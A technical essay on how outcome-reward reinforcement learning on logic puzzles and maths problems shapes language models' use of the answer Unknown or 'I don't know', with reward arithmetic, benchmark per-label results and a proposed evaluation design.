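# Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles and its effect on predicting "Unknown"

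## What "Unknown" means and what an answer-based reward pays for it

A deductive logic problem gives premises and a conclusion, and the solver must decide whether the premises prove the conclusion. Many such problems allow three answers: True if the premises prove the conclusion, False if they prove its negation, and Unknown if they prove neither. Researchers have used problems of this form since around 2020 to test how well language models reason, and more recently to train them with reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes out its reasoning, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, and the training makes responses that ended in a correct answer more likely.

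The aim of such training is usually a higher overall score. What happens to the third answer is a separate matter, because Unknown has an odd double role. It is the correct answer to some problems, and it is also a convenient thing to write when the reasoning has run aground. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to recognise the undecided problems, or to avoid the word, or to overuse it. Which of these the reward favours depends on the mix of training problems, and simple arithmetic settles part of the question before any experiment. (True, False and any specific answer such as a number are determinate labels: everything except Unknown.)

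### Open and closed worlds

Take one fact and three rules:

- Anna is a nurse.
- If someone is a nurse, they are trained.
- If someone is trained, they are not careless.
- If someone is trained and rested, they are quick.

"Anna is trained" is True by the first rule. "Anna is careless" is False because the first two rules together prove that she is not. "Anna is quick" is Unknown. The last rule would prove it if Anna were rested, but the premises don't establish whether she is rested or prove that she is not quick.

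That last verdict depends on the open-world assumption, under which a statement stays undecided if the premises neither prove nor disprove it. The closed-world assumption treats the premises as a complete record, so anything they don't prove is false. People read a railway timetable this way when they conclude that no train runs at three in the morning because none is listed. Under this assumption, "Anna is quick" is False and "Anna is not quick" is True.

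*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) presents versions of one dataset under both the closed-world and open-world assumptions. In both, a fact counts as true if the premises state it or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are true. The closed-world version treats a statement as false if it can't be proved, so its premises contain no negative facts, which would be redundant. The open-world version includes negative facts and rules with negative conclusions, which make it possible to prove a statement False.

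A single proof is enough to establish True or False, but establishing Unknown takes an exhaustive search. One of the systems that Tafjord and colleagues trained derives a one-step consequence of the premises, adds it to them, and repeats until nothing new follows. It then looks in the resulting list for the conclusion, then for its negation, and answers Unknown only if both are missing. For Anna, the only new consequences are "trained" and "not careless", so the list contains neither "quick" nor "not quick".

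If a further premise states that Anna is not rested, the label is still Unknown. The rule gives one way of being quick and does not exclude others, so concluding that she is not quick would be an easy mistake. If the premise instead stated that Anna is rested, the label would be True.

Three benchmarks with this label set recur in the research. ProofWriter, from the Allen Institute for AI, consists of machine-generated theories and questions in templated English, with proofs up to five steps deep. Its closed-world version has the labels True and False, and its open-world version adds Unknown. For *FOLIO*, Han, Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had computer science students and researchers write about 1,430 conclusions over 487 sets of premises, and checked the labels with an inference engine. One set of premises, about wild turkeys, yields all three labels: it is True that Tom is an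 Ocellated turkey, because the premises rule out the other five types, False that he is an Eastern one, and Unknown whether Joey is a wild turkey at all. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, made the 1,500 problems of ProverQA by having a language model write the stories and wording while Prover9, a theorem prover, computed the truth values. The problems are divided into easy, medium and hard, and their labels are True, False and Uncertain, which means the same as Unknown.

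Whether a statement is Unknown also depends on which inferences count as proof. Suppose Ben is careless. Classical logic can apply Anna's rules backwards. A trained person is not careless, so Ben is not trained, so he is not a nurse. The hard level of ProverQA requires such backward steps. ProofWriter's definition, taken literally, only applies rules forwards, which would leave "Ben is a nurse" Unknown. In practice, the two readings rarely seem to give different labels. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, had five language models translate whole ProofWriter problems into first-order logic for Prover9, and the results matched the dataset's open-world labels 97.2% of the time on average.

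### "Unknown" and "I don't know"

"Unknown" is a claim that the premises leave the conclusion open, which a prover can check, whereas "I don't know" is a claim about the speaker. A solver can be certain that a conclusion is open, or have no idea how to settle one that the premises prove. Abstention, which here means declining to give a determinate answer in any wording, covers both cases, so we can learn little from a count of abstentions alone.

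A model working on a three-label problem gives the same answer when the premises don't settle the conclusion and when it fails to find a proof. Canoğlu and Qara observed that models often derive correct intermediate facts, stop before they reach the conclusion, and then answer Uncertain. Their repair gives a rough measure of how often this happens. Whenever a model answered Uncertain, Prover9 tried to prove the conclusion or its negation from the premises and those of the model's own steps that it had already confirmed. The label changed only if Prover9 found a proof. Across four benchmarks and five models, this corrected 326 wrong answers and made 19 correct answers wrong. The repair changed the label on 6.9% of items in FOLIO and 19.4% in the hard part of ProverQA, where average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 78.8%. The repair catches only the errors that a prover can detect, so the true number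 of Uncertain answers given because the model was stuck is probably higher.

Qi and colleagues recorded a case in which a model derived the answer but still chose the wrong label. The premises state that Robert Lewandowski left Bayern Munich and that a player who left a team no longer plays for it. When asked whether he plays for Bayern, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, correctly derived that he no longer does. It only had to turn that conclusion into a label, but it wrote that the question was about playing and not about leaving, and answered "uncertain".

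A model can answer Unknown correctly without having established that the item is undecided. If it gets stuck on every hard item and answers Unknown whenever it is stuck, it will do well on the Unknown items. Detecting this requires two measurements: per-label accuracy, the share of items with a given correct label that the model gets right, and precision on Unknown, the share of its Unknown answers that are correct. If a test has 300 items, 100 for each label, and a model answers Unknown on all 100 undecided items and on half of the others, its accuracy on Unknown is 100%, but its precision is 50% because 100 of its 200 Unknown answers are wrong.

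### Why overall accuracy misleads

On the same 300 items, one model could get 60% of the items under each label right, while another gets 90% of the True and False items right and none of the Unknown ones. Both would have an overall accuracy of 60%. If training turned the first model into the second, overall accuracy would not change. If the second model got 95% of the True and False items right, overall accuracy would rise even though it still got every Unknown item wrong.

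The problem gets worse when the share of Unknown varies within a benchmark. Tafjord and colleagues describe the answers in each ProofWriter dataset as equally divided among the labels, which is reassuring until one splits the questions by difficulty. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, found that the Unknown share in the open-world version falls from 69% at depth 0 to 3% at depth 5. Depth normally means the number of steps in the proof. An undecided question has no proof, so it inherits the depth of its deepest failing search, and evidently few failing searches run as deep as five steps. By their calculation, writing Unknown on every question would earn 66% on the shallowest questions and only 4% on the deepest. (They do not explain why these scores differ slightly from the shares.)

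That strategy involves no reasoning, yet its accuracy would fall steeply with depth, as if the model had difficulty with long proofs. If training merely made the model answer Unknown less often, accuracy would rise at depth 5 and drop at depth 0, and a reader who saw only the deep questions would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to reason through more steps.

Huang and colleagues dealt with this by drawing equal numbers of True, False and Unknown items at every depth, so that always giving the same answer scores 33.3% at each depth. On that version, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, scored 40.3% before any further training when it had to choose a label without writing out its reasoning. More simply, Tafjord and colleagues reported the unprovable questions in a separate row in some of their results, which in the open-world version amounts to per-label accuracy on Unknown. Their largest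 model, fine-tuned on examples from the same generator, got 99.4% of those questions right. A model can therefore learn the label, at least by imitation and on familiar material, but it is less clear whether a reward for right answers teaches it.

### Outcome rewards and GRPO

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer and sometimes its format, while a process reward also depends on whether the reasoning steps are valid. Outcome rewards are easy to compute because a program can compare the model's label with the correct one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reported that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning used right-or-wrong outcome rewards.

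The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. According to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It descends from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains a second network to estimate how well a response ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares responses to the same question with one another. One round goes as follows, on the account in *SVoT* (2026):

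1. The current model produces a group of $G$ complete responses, called rollouts, to one question.
2. A reward function scores each rollout. In the standard version, which *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025) spells out, rollout $i$ gets $r_i = 1$ if an automatic checker accepts it and $r_i = 0$ otherwise.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, its distance from the group average in standard deviations:

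$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. An update raises the probability of the tokens (word pieces) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A clipping rule limits how much a token can gain from one update, and a further term penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the correct label is Unknown and, in a group of eight rollouts, two end in Unknown and six in False. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. In general, if a share $s$ of the group is correct, a correct rollout gets $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{s/(1-s)}$. A correct rollout's advantage is therefore larger when fewer rollouts are correct, reaching +2.65 for a single correct Unknown among eight.

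Every token of a rollout, including the reasoning, gets the same advantage. If the label is Unknown, a rollout that searches the premises exhaustively and one that stops after two lines get the same credit, provided both answer Unknown.

When all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no learning signal. *RePO* (2025) lists this among GRPO's limitations and notes that it happens on very easy and very hard questions, and when the model's outputs become too uniform. A model that never answers Unknown gets only zeros on the undecided items, so it has no successful rollout to learn from. If it always answers Unknown, it gets all ones on the undecided items and all zeros on the others, so the reward cannot correct this label collapse, in which a model gives every item the same label.

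### When Unknown pays

Let $p$ be the chance that an item is undecided, and let $q$ be the chance that the model picks the right determinate label when there is one. With a reward of 1 for any correct label and 0 otherwise, answering Unknown earns $p$ on average. Giving a determinate answer earns $(1-p)q$, since there has to be a determinate answer and the model has to hit it. Unknown is the better bet when

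$$p > (1-p)\,q, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q < \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose first that $p = 0$, as in a training set where every puzzle has a solution. Unknown gets no reward, so any guess with some chance of being correct has a higher expected reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise concludes that never abstaining is the best strategy on benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know". *Beyond Binary Rewards* argues that training with rewards that don't penalize guessing often makes a model's confidence less reliable and increases its wrong answers in other domains. When every puzzle has a solution, neither the answer Unknown nor the admission "I don't know" is rewarded, so the model has no incentive to keep using either.

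In a set with equally many True, False and Unknown items, $p = 1/3$, and a model that guesses between True and False has $q = 1/2$. Its expected reward is $2/3 \times 1/2 = 1/3$, the same as for always answering Unknown. A small gain in accuracy makes True or False the better choice. At $q = 0.6$, a determinate answer has an expected reward of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for Unknown, so a model that cannot tell which items are undecided does best by never answering Unknown.

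At $p = 1/2$ the threshold reaches 1. Unknown earns 0.5 and a determinate answer earns $q/2$, so Unknown earns more unless the model is perfect on the answerable half. The type of answer also matters, because a guess between True and False is right half the time, while a guess at the numerical answer to a maths problem is almost never right. If $q$ is 0.05, Unknown earns more once about 5% of the items are undecided.

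These comparisons assume a model with no idea which items are undecided. A model that could always tell would get the full reward on every item, so nothing in the reward opposes the correct use of Unknown once undecided items are in the training data. Real models fall in between, and here the base rate does something subtler. Suppose that a third of the items are undecided and that the model finds the proof or disproof in 70% of the cases where one exists, without ever inventing a false one. After a search that turned up nothing, the chance that the item really is undecided is

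$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-0.7)} = \frac{0.333}{0.333 + 0.2} = 0.625.$$

Unknown now earns 0.625, and a guess between True and False earns half of the remainder, 0.19. The reward therefore favours writing Unknown after a failed search, although three in eight of those items have an answer that the model missed. If only a tenth of the items are undecided, Unknown earns 0.27 and a guess earns 0.36, so the reward favours guessing. In both mixes, the reward does not depend on why the search failed. On a balanced dataset, an outcome reward would encourage the habit that Canoğlu and Qara observed, of stopping short and answering Uncertain.

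### Penalties for wrong answers

Penalizing wrong answers does not discourage bluffing if a wrong Unknown gets the same penalty as any other wrong answer. With a penalty of $c$, each option's expected reward is $(1+c)$ times its chance of being right, minus $c$, so the option more likely to be right is still the better one. In GRPO, even the advantages stay the same, because replacing rewards of 1 and 0 with +1 and −1 doubles both the distances from the group mean and the standard deviation they are divided by.

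The penalty has to single out wrong determinate answers, leaving a wrong Unknown at 0. A determinate answer then earns $(1-p)q - c\,[1-(1-p)q]$, Unknown still earns $p$, and Unknown is the better bet when

$$q < \frac{p + c}{(1+c)(1-p)}.$$

The table gives this threshold for a few combinations. Where it is 1 or more, predicting Unknown increases the expected reward for every model that is less than perfect on the answerable items.

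| Share of undecided items ($p$) | No penalty | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1/10 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | above 1 | above 1 |

With no undecided items, the formula reduces to $c/(1+c)$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses this rule in proposing that test instructions state how confident a model must be before it answers. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 9 to 0.9. (The paper pairs 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) With undecided items, much smaller penalties have the same effect, and it is easy to set the penalty too high. In a balanced three-label set, a penalty of 1 is enough to make always answering Unknown score at least as high as never answering it, however well the model tells True from False.

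Under GRPO, the penalty changes the advantages only on answerable items, where it distinguishes a wrong determinate answer from a wrong Unknown. On an undecided item, the reward is 1 for Unknown and $-c$ for anything else. Normalisation cancels the size of the gap between these two values, so the advantages are the same as without the penalty.

Take an item whose correct label is True, with two rollouts that end in True, three in False and three in Unknown. Without a penalty, the Unknown rollouts get an advantage of −0.58, the same as the False ones. With a penalty of 1 for wrong determinate answers, the mean reward drops to −0.125. The Unknown rollouts, with a reward of 0, are now above average and get an advantage of +0.16, while the False ones fall to −1.12. The update makes Unknown slightly more likely, even though the item has a determinate answer and the model found it in two of eight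 attempts. At this penalty, this happens whenever the wrong determinate answers in a group outnumber the right ones, which on hard problems is most of the time early in training. If the aim is for the model to say "I don't know" when it can't reliably solve a problem, this is the intended behaviour. As training in when to use Unknown, it is plainly wrong, because the premises do settle the conclusion. One way to separate the two aims is to reward abstention separately from the labels, as *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) does for "I don't know".

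## Training on puzzles and maths problems that always have an answer

Many problem sets for training reasoning contain only problems with a solution, so answering Unknown never earns a reward. Several experiments used logic puzzles of this kind, but none measured how often the models answered Unknown afterwards. The nearest direct measurement comes from maths, where one group found that models answered "I don't know" to unanswerable problems much less often after training.

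### Knights and Knaves

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver works out who is which from what each person says. In an example from *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Oliver is a knight, his statement is true, so Zoey is a knave. If he is a knave, his statement is false, and because he is not a knight, it can only be false if Zoey is a knave. Zoey is therefore a knave in either case, so what she says about Oliver is false and he is a knight.

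The program that generates these puzzles guarantees that each has exactly one solution. Without that guarantee, undecided puzzles would be easy to produce. For example, if Oliver says nothing, Zoey could be a knight and Oliver a knave, or the other way round, and an open-world benchmark would label "Zoey is a knight" Unknown. A model trained on the generator's output is never given such a case.

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. They used a modified version of REINFORCE++, which did better than GRPO in their comparison. A response gained 1 point if it put its reasoning and answer in separate tagged sections, and lost 1 point if it didn't. A fully correct answer gained another 2 points, a wrong one lost 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one lost 2.

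The −2 score for an unreadable answer matters for Unknown. The instructions told the model to state each character's identity, so "it cannot be determined" would most likely count as unreadable and score half a point lower than a wrong guess. A penalty meant to discourage bluffing would instead score a wrong answer below an abstention. Even on a seven-person puzzle, which has 128 possible assignments, a random guess has an expected answer score of −1.47, which is higher than −2.

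Training raised average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people from 19% to 89%. On eight-person puzzles, which are larger than any in the training set, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%. Responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first thousand training steps and included more checking and backtracking, with sentences such as "I am not entirely sure; let's re-check this step". Such doubt appears only in the reasoning, because the answer format doesn't allow for it. In one five-person puzzle, the model writes that it cannot yet determine whether Chloe tells the truth, then moves on to a definite verdict about William. This is a sensible approach when every puzzle has one solution, because further reasoning can settle anything still undetermined.

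Xie and colleagues tested the model on more puzzles from the same generator and on two American mathematics competitions, the AIME and the AMC, where its scores rose by 125% and 38% relative to the starting model. They also altered some training puzzles slightly to check for memorisation. In their example, Zoey instead says that either Oliver or she is a knight. Oliver's statement still makes Zoey a knave, so her claim is false and both are knaves, which is again the only solution. None of these tests has an Unknown label or any other way to credit a model for answering that the premises leave something open.

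### Other synthetic training sets

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *SynLogic*, extended this approach to 35 kinds of task, including Sudoku, ciphers and arithmetic puzzles. Automated checks confirmed that the generated problems were solvable. The researchers kept the problems easy enough that DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini could solve a problem at least once in ten attempts. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. They trained the 7B and 32B base versions of Qwen2.5 (those without instruction training) on about 16,000 easier and 33,000 harder problems.

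On KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark meant to depend little on background knowledge, the 7B model's score rose from 11.6% to 48.1% and the 32B model's from 10.9% to 62.2%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, the 7B model's score rose from 45.2% to 66.5% and the 32B model's from 58.4% to 85.8%. Both models also improved on three sets of maths problems. Liu and colleagues gave no results by label for any of these tests.

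One of their benchmarks contains an open-world test, but its result appears only as part of a total score. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one. Its BoardgameQA task gives facts and rules, some of which override others, and asks whether a statement is proved, disproved or unknown. The correct answer is "unknown" for a third of the items. Most of the models tested in the paper answered "unknown" too often, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 31.0%, slightly below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

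SynLogic training raised the 7B model's score on the whole benchmark from 3.8% to 8.0% and the 32B model's from 3.3% to 25.5%. These totals are almost no guide to performance on BoardgameQA. Liu and colleagues report 12.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is close to the plain average of that model's 23 task scores in Kazemi and colleagues' results, so each task presumably counts for about one twenty-third of the total. A gain or loss of 20 points on BoardgameQA would move the total by less than one point.

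The training set may also have included some undecided questions. The harder benchmark has a task called Web of Lies, and in one variant the truthfulness of some people remains unknown. Liu and colleagues list a Web of Lies task among their 35, but describe it only as working out truth-tellers and liars from logical statements. If their generator imitates the newer version, a few of its answers would include "unknown".

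In March 2026, a third group, Kabra, Yin and colleagues, examined whether training on made-up problems helps with questions about real facts. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, they used GRPO to train several small models on 10,000 problems from one of four generators. These covered arithmetic, family trees, knights and knaves, and fictional people with encyclopedia-style biographies. The knights and knaves generator came from Reasoning Gym, a public library of problem generators, and it also gives every puzzle a unique solution, according to *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026).

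The tests were five sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages. After training on the fictional biographies, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored between 56% and 131% higher in relative terms. None of these tests has an Unknown label either. For one of them, MuSiQue, Kabra and colleagues chose the answerable part of the dataset so that every question could be answered from the supplied text. The unanswerable questions they left out would have been a convenient test of whether the model predicts Unknown.

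*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) came even closer to a direct test. It removed the Uncertain items from ProverQA, split the rest into training and test sets, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 problems. Testing the trained model on the removed items would have shown how reinforcement learning on only True and False problems affects predictions of Uncertain, with the wording and style of the problems held constant.

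### Maths problems with the answer taken away

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) made the measurement that the puzzle studies lack, but for maths. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, they used Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm related to GRPO, to train four models on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems. Two were base models, Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller, maths-oriented Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already learned to follow instructions.

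To create unanswerable problems, the researchers had o3-mini edit answerable ones in one of five ways: deleting a necessary condition, making one vague, adding an unrealistic one, asking about something absent from the problem, or removing the question. It could also leave unsuitable problems unedited. Two of the researchers checked 300 samples by hand and judged about 87% of o3-mini's edits correct, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. Their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.519), which suggests that it can be hard to tell whether an edited competition problem still has an answer. For testing, the team used 246 edited problems that people had verified.

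In one of their examples, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. In the original problem, the integers start at 1, so the answer is 7. Without that starting point, the integers could also run from 18 to 52 with 21 erased, or from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. A model trained only on answerable problems assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37. This resembles assuming that Anna is rested because the rule about quick people requires it.

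Every prompt, in training and in testing, included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Refusal rates still fell for all four models on all three unanswerable test sets. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 0% or 1% on that set. Shi and colleagues report that the largest relative declines were more than 80%, but the starting rates were low, averaging between 0% and 20% across the three sets for every model.

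The researchers counted a refusal only if the final answer was exactly "I don't know." A response that explained what was missing but ended with another phrase would count as a failure to refuse. So some of the measured decline could be a change in wording, although the wrong answer of 37 shows that at least some of it is real.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those. Refusing an answerable problem still earned 0, as did any wrong answer. Each cell below gives the result of training on answerable problems only, followed by the result with the 10% replacement. The top three rows show refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the others show accuracy on answerable ones.

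| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP (word problems) | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.79 |
| Edited competition problems | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| SelfAware (factual) | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.01 → 0.70 |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
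| MATH-500 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.43 → 0.40 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Minerva (undergraduate) | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

Three models learned to refuse and lost a little accuracy. The largest losses are on the AMC, which has only 40 problems, and they may have little to do with refusing. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost ten points there although it had barely learned to refuse. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's five-point loss on GSM8K is more informative because that test has 1,320 questions.

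Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems and solved 85% of the answerable ones in GSM8K, so it refused at most 15% of the answerable ones. Accuracy on the harder sets is much weaker evidence that the models weren't refusing too often, because refusing a problem that a model would have got wrong anyway leaves accuracy unchanged, and on OlympiadBench three quarters of the answers were already wrong. By the reward inequality, when 10% of items are unanswerable, refusing has the higher expected reward on any problem the model has less than about an 11% chance of solving. The models may therefore have refused many hard but solvable problems without lowering these accuracy figures.

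The same gap affects the claim of transfer to other tasks. SelfAware consists of factual questions without an answer, such as where all aliens are located. Training on maths alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on these questions from 1% to 94%, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to reason about their own uncertainty. But all of their answerable test questions were maths problems. A model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware. The result therefore shows that refusing carried over to factual questions, but not whether the models could tell which factual questions had an answer.

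The effect also depended on the share of unanswerable problems in training. With 1%, refusal rates barely differed from those with none. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had learned almost nothing from 10%, refused about 90% of unanswerable questions after training with 30%. This is plausibly because a model that hardly ever writes "I don't know" rarely produces a refusal for the algorithm to reward, and a larger share gives it more chances to do so. At 50%, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 0.50 and 0.53. At that share, a model that couldn't tell which problems were answerable would have earned the most reward by refusing all of them. None of the four models did so, which is good evidence that they were picking up something in the problems themselves.

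### Does the maths result carry over to logic?

There is reason to expect the same decline after puzzle training, because in both cases only determinate answers earn reward. An open-world benchmark lists Unknown among the permitted answers, which might lead the model to use it again, but the maths prompts also offered "I don't know" and the rate still fell.

A closer look at how the training acts on a particular answer makes the argument less secure. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to decide whether a goal follows from facts and if-then rules. The model answers DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. These problems contain no negation, so an underivable goal is one that an open-world benchmark would label Unknown. For a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation,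 they calculated how strongly a group of rollouts pushes the model towards UNDERIVABLE, on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[P] = (n-1)\,h\,(1-h)\,(\mu_U - \mu_D)$$

Here $n$ is the number of rollouts, $h$ is the probability that the model answers UNDERIVABLE on this item, and $\mu_U$ and $\mu_D$ are the average rewards for UNDERIVABLE and for the determinate answer. The update from one item also shifts the model's answers on other items, including ones outside the training batch, to the extent that their gradients are similar. Training on problems where the determinate answer is right can therefore make the model more likely to give that answer on problems where it is wrong.

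Bottman and Oblomkov saw signs of this spillover in a second task, in which models judged whether Python functions were correct. In some runs, the reward favoured finding the bugs in faulty functions, yet the models first drifted towards calling those functions correct. This drift did not occur in the one run with no correct functions. Their reward deliberately gave credit for some unverified answers, so their results can't be used to predict what an ordinary outcome reward would do, although the spillover does not depend on that feature.

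The same analysis applies to Unknown as to UNDERIVABLE. If every training problem has a determinate answer, the reward difference is negative and every push is away from Unknown. The size of the push depends on $h(1-h)$, so a model that writes Unknown in 30% of its rollouts gets about 21 times the push of a model that writes it in 1%, and a model that never writes it gets none. Shi and colleagues offered "I don't know" in every training prompt, so their models had regular chances to use it and lose reward. Logic-RL told the model to name each person as a knight or a knave. If its rollouts almost never said that something was undetermined, the reward had almost no such statements to suppress, even with its severe penalty for unreadable answers. The formula describes GRPO, which neither group used for these runs, but their algorithms also learn only from responses the model produces.

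The starting points also differ. The maths models refused too rarely before training, so any further decline did harm. On logic problems, models often give up too readily. Most of those that Kazemi and colleagues tested overused "unknown", and Canoğlu and Qara found that models stopped short of a proof and answered Uncertain. Puzzle training that makes a model search longer could turn many of these wrong Unknowns into correct determinate answers, so the model would use Unknown less often and more accurately.

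Listing Unknown as a label may also have more effect than the maths prompts did. "If you don't know the answer" describes a fallback for a solver who has failed, whereas a three-way choice presents Unknown as a possible finding. The maths tests also used the same answer format as the training, so the habit of filling the box with a number transferred directly. Puzzle training rewards sentences like "Zoey is a knave", which don't favour the words True and False over Unknown. A model can also still represent a distinction after training has suppressed the answer that expresses it. When one of Bottman and Oblomkov's models had largely stopped answering UNDERIVABLE, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) could still identify the underivable goals. A prompt that asks for the distinction directly might recover it, though Bottman and Oblomkov did not test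 this on an open-world benchmark.

However, solving puzzles with unique solutions may teach a bad method for open-world problems. Once a solver finds an assignment of knights and knaves that fits every statement, it can stop, because no other assignment will fit. On an open-world problem, a fitting assignment in which the conclusion is true shows only that it could be true. To establish Unknown, the solver must also find a fitting assignment in which the conclusion is false. A model that has learned to stop at the first fit would answer True to "Zoey is a knight" in the puzzle where Oliver says nothing, if it tried that possibility first. The maths study doesn't show how common this error would be, and an accuracy gain on determinate items could easily hide it.

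### What a test of the puzzle-trained model would have to report

The missing experiment needs no new training, so it would take little compute by the standards of the field. It would test the model that Xie and colleagues started from, and checkpoints saved during their training, on the same open-world problems. These could come from ProofWriter, with equal numbers of each label at every depth as in Huang and colleagues' version, or from FOLIO and ProverQA, whose wording is more varied.

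The essential result is a table comparing the correct labels with the model's labels, with a separate column for unreadable answers. The column is needed because reinforcement learning can raise scores just by fixing the answer format. Kabra and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a reward only for putting its answer in the right tags, and its score on HotpotQA, one of their multi-hop datasets, rose from 0.02 to 0.43. If the puzzle-trained model seemed to gain or lose accuracy on Unknown, one would first want to rule out a change in formatting.

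The table also distinguishes changes that accuracy on Unknown alone would not. Suppose the starting model answers Unknown on 80 of 100 undecided items and 80 of 200 others, so its accuracy on Unknown is 80% and its precision is 50%. If the trained model answers Unknown on 70 of the undecided items and 30 of the others, its accuracy on Unknown has dropped to 70%, but its precision has risen to 70%, and it has mostly stopped answering Unknown on problems that have an answer. If the figures are 50 and 50, precision is still 50%, and the model has only become less likely to answer Unknown. With 100 items per label, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 14 points between two models near 50% accuracy. With 500, that falls to about 6 points, so the test needs several hundred items per label.

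The wording of the prompt should vary, because much of the uncertainty is about whether listing Unknown as an option restores its use. The same problems could appear with Unknown as a third label, with "I don't know" as a fallback, and with neither. Another set should use Knights and Knaves puzzles with a statement removed, so that more than one assignment fits. These puzzles keep the training format and would be the closest logical counterpart to the edited maths problems. For them, the report should give how often each checkpoint correctly marks a person's identity as undetermined, how often it wrongly does so on intact puzzles, and how often the starting model does so in its training rollouts. If the starting model almost never does, a later decline in Unknown cannot have come from the reward acting on that answer directly, and a habit of assuming a unique solution becomes the more likely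 cause.

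## Released reasoning models, label by label

*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models released by companies on open-world logic problems and reported accuracy for each label. The newest is GPT-5.5, in a version from April 2026. Six of the ten are reasoning models. Five of these learned through reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer, and the sixth learned to imitate one of the five. This evidence is less direct than the missing experiment would give, because it compares different models rather than one model before and after training.

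### How JustLogic builds its items

A program builds each argument from one to seven inferences, each in one of seven standard forms, such as modus ponens (from "if p, then q" and "p", conclude "q"). It then replaces the letters with random sentences from a database of general statements, so knowledge of the world is little help. One example has three premises: either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark; if relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus; and if dogs can bark, then fertilizers contain phosphorus. It follows that fertilizers contain phosphorus.

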